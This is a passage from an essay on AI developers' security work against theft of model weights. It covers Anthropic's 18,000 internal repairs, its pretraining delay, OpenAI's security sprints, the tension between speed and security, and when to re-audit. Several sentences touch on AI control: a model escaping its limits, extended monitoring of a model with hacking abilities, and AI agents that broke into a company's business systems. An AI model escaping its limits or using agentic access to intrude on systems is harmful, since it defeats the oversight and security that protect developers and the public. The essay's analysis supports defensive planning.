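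The programme's scope was too narrow, so better repairs elsewhere would not have helped. An inventory meant only to prevent theft could easily have the same gap. The example developer lists outside evaluators as an area, but its auditor looks mainly at what they could take and might never check what a model could do from the evaluators' machines.

### What 18,000 repairs show

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. The figure of more than 18,000 internal repairs also comes from this essay. Mathur adds that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, written with Claude's help, and planned to move more research into restricted clusters like those it had set up for its most sensitive models.

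The count shows that Anthropic is searching hard and can make many repairs, but not that the company was unusually insecure. Amodei called the number representative of what AI is finding across the industry, and Birchler (2026), in *AI thinks different*, considered it far below the highest among companies that had used Mythos to scan their systems.

The total doesn't show how serious the issues were. By comparison, Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed roughly 972 vulnerabilities, 112 of them critical, according to a news report quoted by Schneier (2026). Even a breakdown by severity would not show how many of Anthropic's 18,000 issues lay on a path to the weights.

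The number of fixed findings also depends on what the company counts as a fix. Anthropic runs a separate programme that looks for flaws in other people's software. Its dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November, of which outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). A related ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic can repair its internal systems much faster because it controls them, but an auditor should still ask whether "fixed" means that someone wrote a patch, installed it or retested it.

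If Anthropic has not retested its repairs, an auditor could check a random sample of 300. If all 300 worked, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of all the repairs, or 180, had failed. At an hour each, the checks would take less than two months.

The number of issues that the search missed is harder to estimate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for 21 known bugs without hints. Claude Mythos 5.2 did best, finding 15. It may have remembered some of them from its training data, and it found only five of the nine that no model recognised. If the success rate of Anthropic's internal search was between these two rates, it found 18,000 issues and missed another 7,200 to 14,400. The test used logic bugs in a few software libraries, so these figures only illustrate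 how many issues could remain.

A company can better estimate how many faults remain unfound by searching twice. Suppose an AI scanner finds 200 faults in the example developer's weight storage, and human testers who haven't seen its results find 50, of which 40 are also on the scanner's list. The scanner found 80 per cent of the testers' faults. If it found the same share of all faults, there are about 250 in total. The two searches together found 210, so about 40 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are hard for both people and software to find.

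### The training delay

Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, and this delay works like an exit criterion for the whole company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic decided not to train its next generation of models until its security and alignment improved.

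One reader asked below that post whether the pause might be a natural gap between training runs. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Its author still believes the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share-offering filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

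The filing is good evidence of a delay, but no evidence that the weights are now safe. Anthropic could let an outside auditor see the criteria and the retest results before training starts in January, then publish only whether it had met each criterion. If it starts training without meeting them all, it should explain what changed.

### Priorities that change in public

In May 2026 Anthropic changed the order of security work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. It moved the first deadline for its long-range security research, including the work on isolated networks, from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could first work on a long list of basic improvements. This decision looks right, since basic improvements reduce risk at once, while isolated networks might take years. In October Anthropic judged that it had broadly met the postponed goals.

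The company aims to complete a "strong majority" of the basic improvements by 1 July 2027. The public list is redacted, so outsiders don't know the total and cannot check whether the company has met the target. The target also seems inconsistent with the roadmap's remark that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". A company that finishes 45 of 50 repairs could leave the five that together give an attacker a path to its weights. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a rigid target would tempt managers to remove difficult items from the list. A better target would require every repair on a known path to the weights and a strong majority of the rest.

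Anthropic shares the full roadmap with its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. This helps departments coordinate, but it also gives any employee who might turn malicious information that Anthropic redacts partly to keep it from attackers. The company could share the goals with all staff and restrict the details of unfinished repairs to those who need them.

On 19 October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it was building more of its own sites. Adding them while the buildings are still under construction is sensible.

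### OpenAI's security sprints

OpenAI also reassigned staff to fix bugs. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* describes a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers using the company's Codex tool to analyse reported bugs, recreate them in controlled conditions and develop patches. This is probably the August reassignment that Reuters reported. Engineers who recreate a bug first can test the patch by trying to recreate the bug again, which should fail if the patch works.

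On 2 November OpenAI announced another sprint (a short period of concentrated work) with Cathedral Systems, whose agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems the month before. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses and test fixes. OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws. NDTV noted that the announcement came after Reuters had asked OpenAI about former employees' complaints, but the plan is useful whatever prompted it.

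Anthropic's teams had to meet their exit criteria before they could return to normal work, while OpenAI applied its criteria to research workloads. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's method seems stronger because an unrepaired system stays off even if managers want their engineers back. It also gives researchers a reason to help with the repair, though they may press for easier requirements.

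### Speed against security

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI leaders could not give up speed for security. He thought they valued speed more even when the threat came from America's greatest adversaries. OpenAI has responded to such criticism by saying that its recent actions show it "identifying risks and responding decisively".

The events of 2026 support both sides. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while Anthropic postponed a generation of models. Companies that cared only about speed would have done neither. But OpenAI acted after a serious incident, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November while preparing its delay. The share-offering filing warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors.

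Competition discourages delay, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic's delay uses up six weeks of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese models. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the delay saves more of the lead than it uses only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 12 percentage points for a twelve-month lead, or 23 for a six-month lead. The example developer's audit lowered it by 6.5 points a year, so by this measure it would justify a six-week delay only if the repairs lasted for about two to four years.

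The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which is the main argument for legal requirements. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training as well as releases, and argues that voluntary commitments are not enough because one careless company could endanger the public. A shared rule would also mean that a company that stopped for repairs fell less far behind its competitors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but asks who would audit them, and worries that a determined company could satisfy the wording without improving its safety.

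The White House accord is voluntary, and the EU and Californian rules let developers set much of the security standard. A stricter rule could require developers to block any known path to the weights within days and have an independent tester confirm the repair. This would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be secure. It would also delay research less than a fixed pause, at least for a company with few such paths.

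### When to audit again

A yearly audit is easy to plan but takes no account of how quickly each area changes. At 2 per cent a week, about 23 per cent of the firewall's rules will have changed after three months, so the company should probably retest them at least every quarter. Decisions about who approves access change more slowly, so a yearly check may be enough. The company should carry out other audits in response to events.

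| Event | What to audit again | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new cluster or data centre | Entry, hardware, outbound rules and the list of weight copies | Before any weights arrive |
| A new supplier or outside evaluator | Its accounts, its connections and any environment where it runs the models | Before access begins |
| A more capable model | The ranking of all areas, and the limits on AI agents | Before training, and again if tests show unexpected abilities |
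| An intrusion or suspected theft | The path used, and other paths that share a step with it | As soon as investigators have saved the logs |
| An incident at another developer | The same weakness in the company's own systems | Within days |
| A discovery that weakens a control | Every system that relies on that control | Most exposed systems first |

A more capable model is worth more to a thief and could do more damage if it escaped its limits. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It required the strictest safeguards for Astra, and many workloads stayed paused until they complied.

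Code in which an older model found no bugs may also need another scan when a better model becomes available, even if the code hasn't changed. In the test with 21 known bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Incidents elsewhere can warn a developer to check its own systems. Anthropic found its July incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate. WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* reports that on 5 December the two companies announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. American and British authorities had set a goal of 2031 for moving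 to encryption that resists quantum computers. An auditor at any developer could now ask for a list of the encryption that protects the developer's weights, backups and logins.

The company should keep part of its audit budget free for such events. If the example developer has another 45 days next year, the build pipeline and the office sweeps would take 30 of them and leave 15 in reserve. The data centre needs 25, so it would go unexamined for a second year unless the company found at least ten more days and used the whole reserve.
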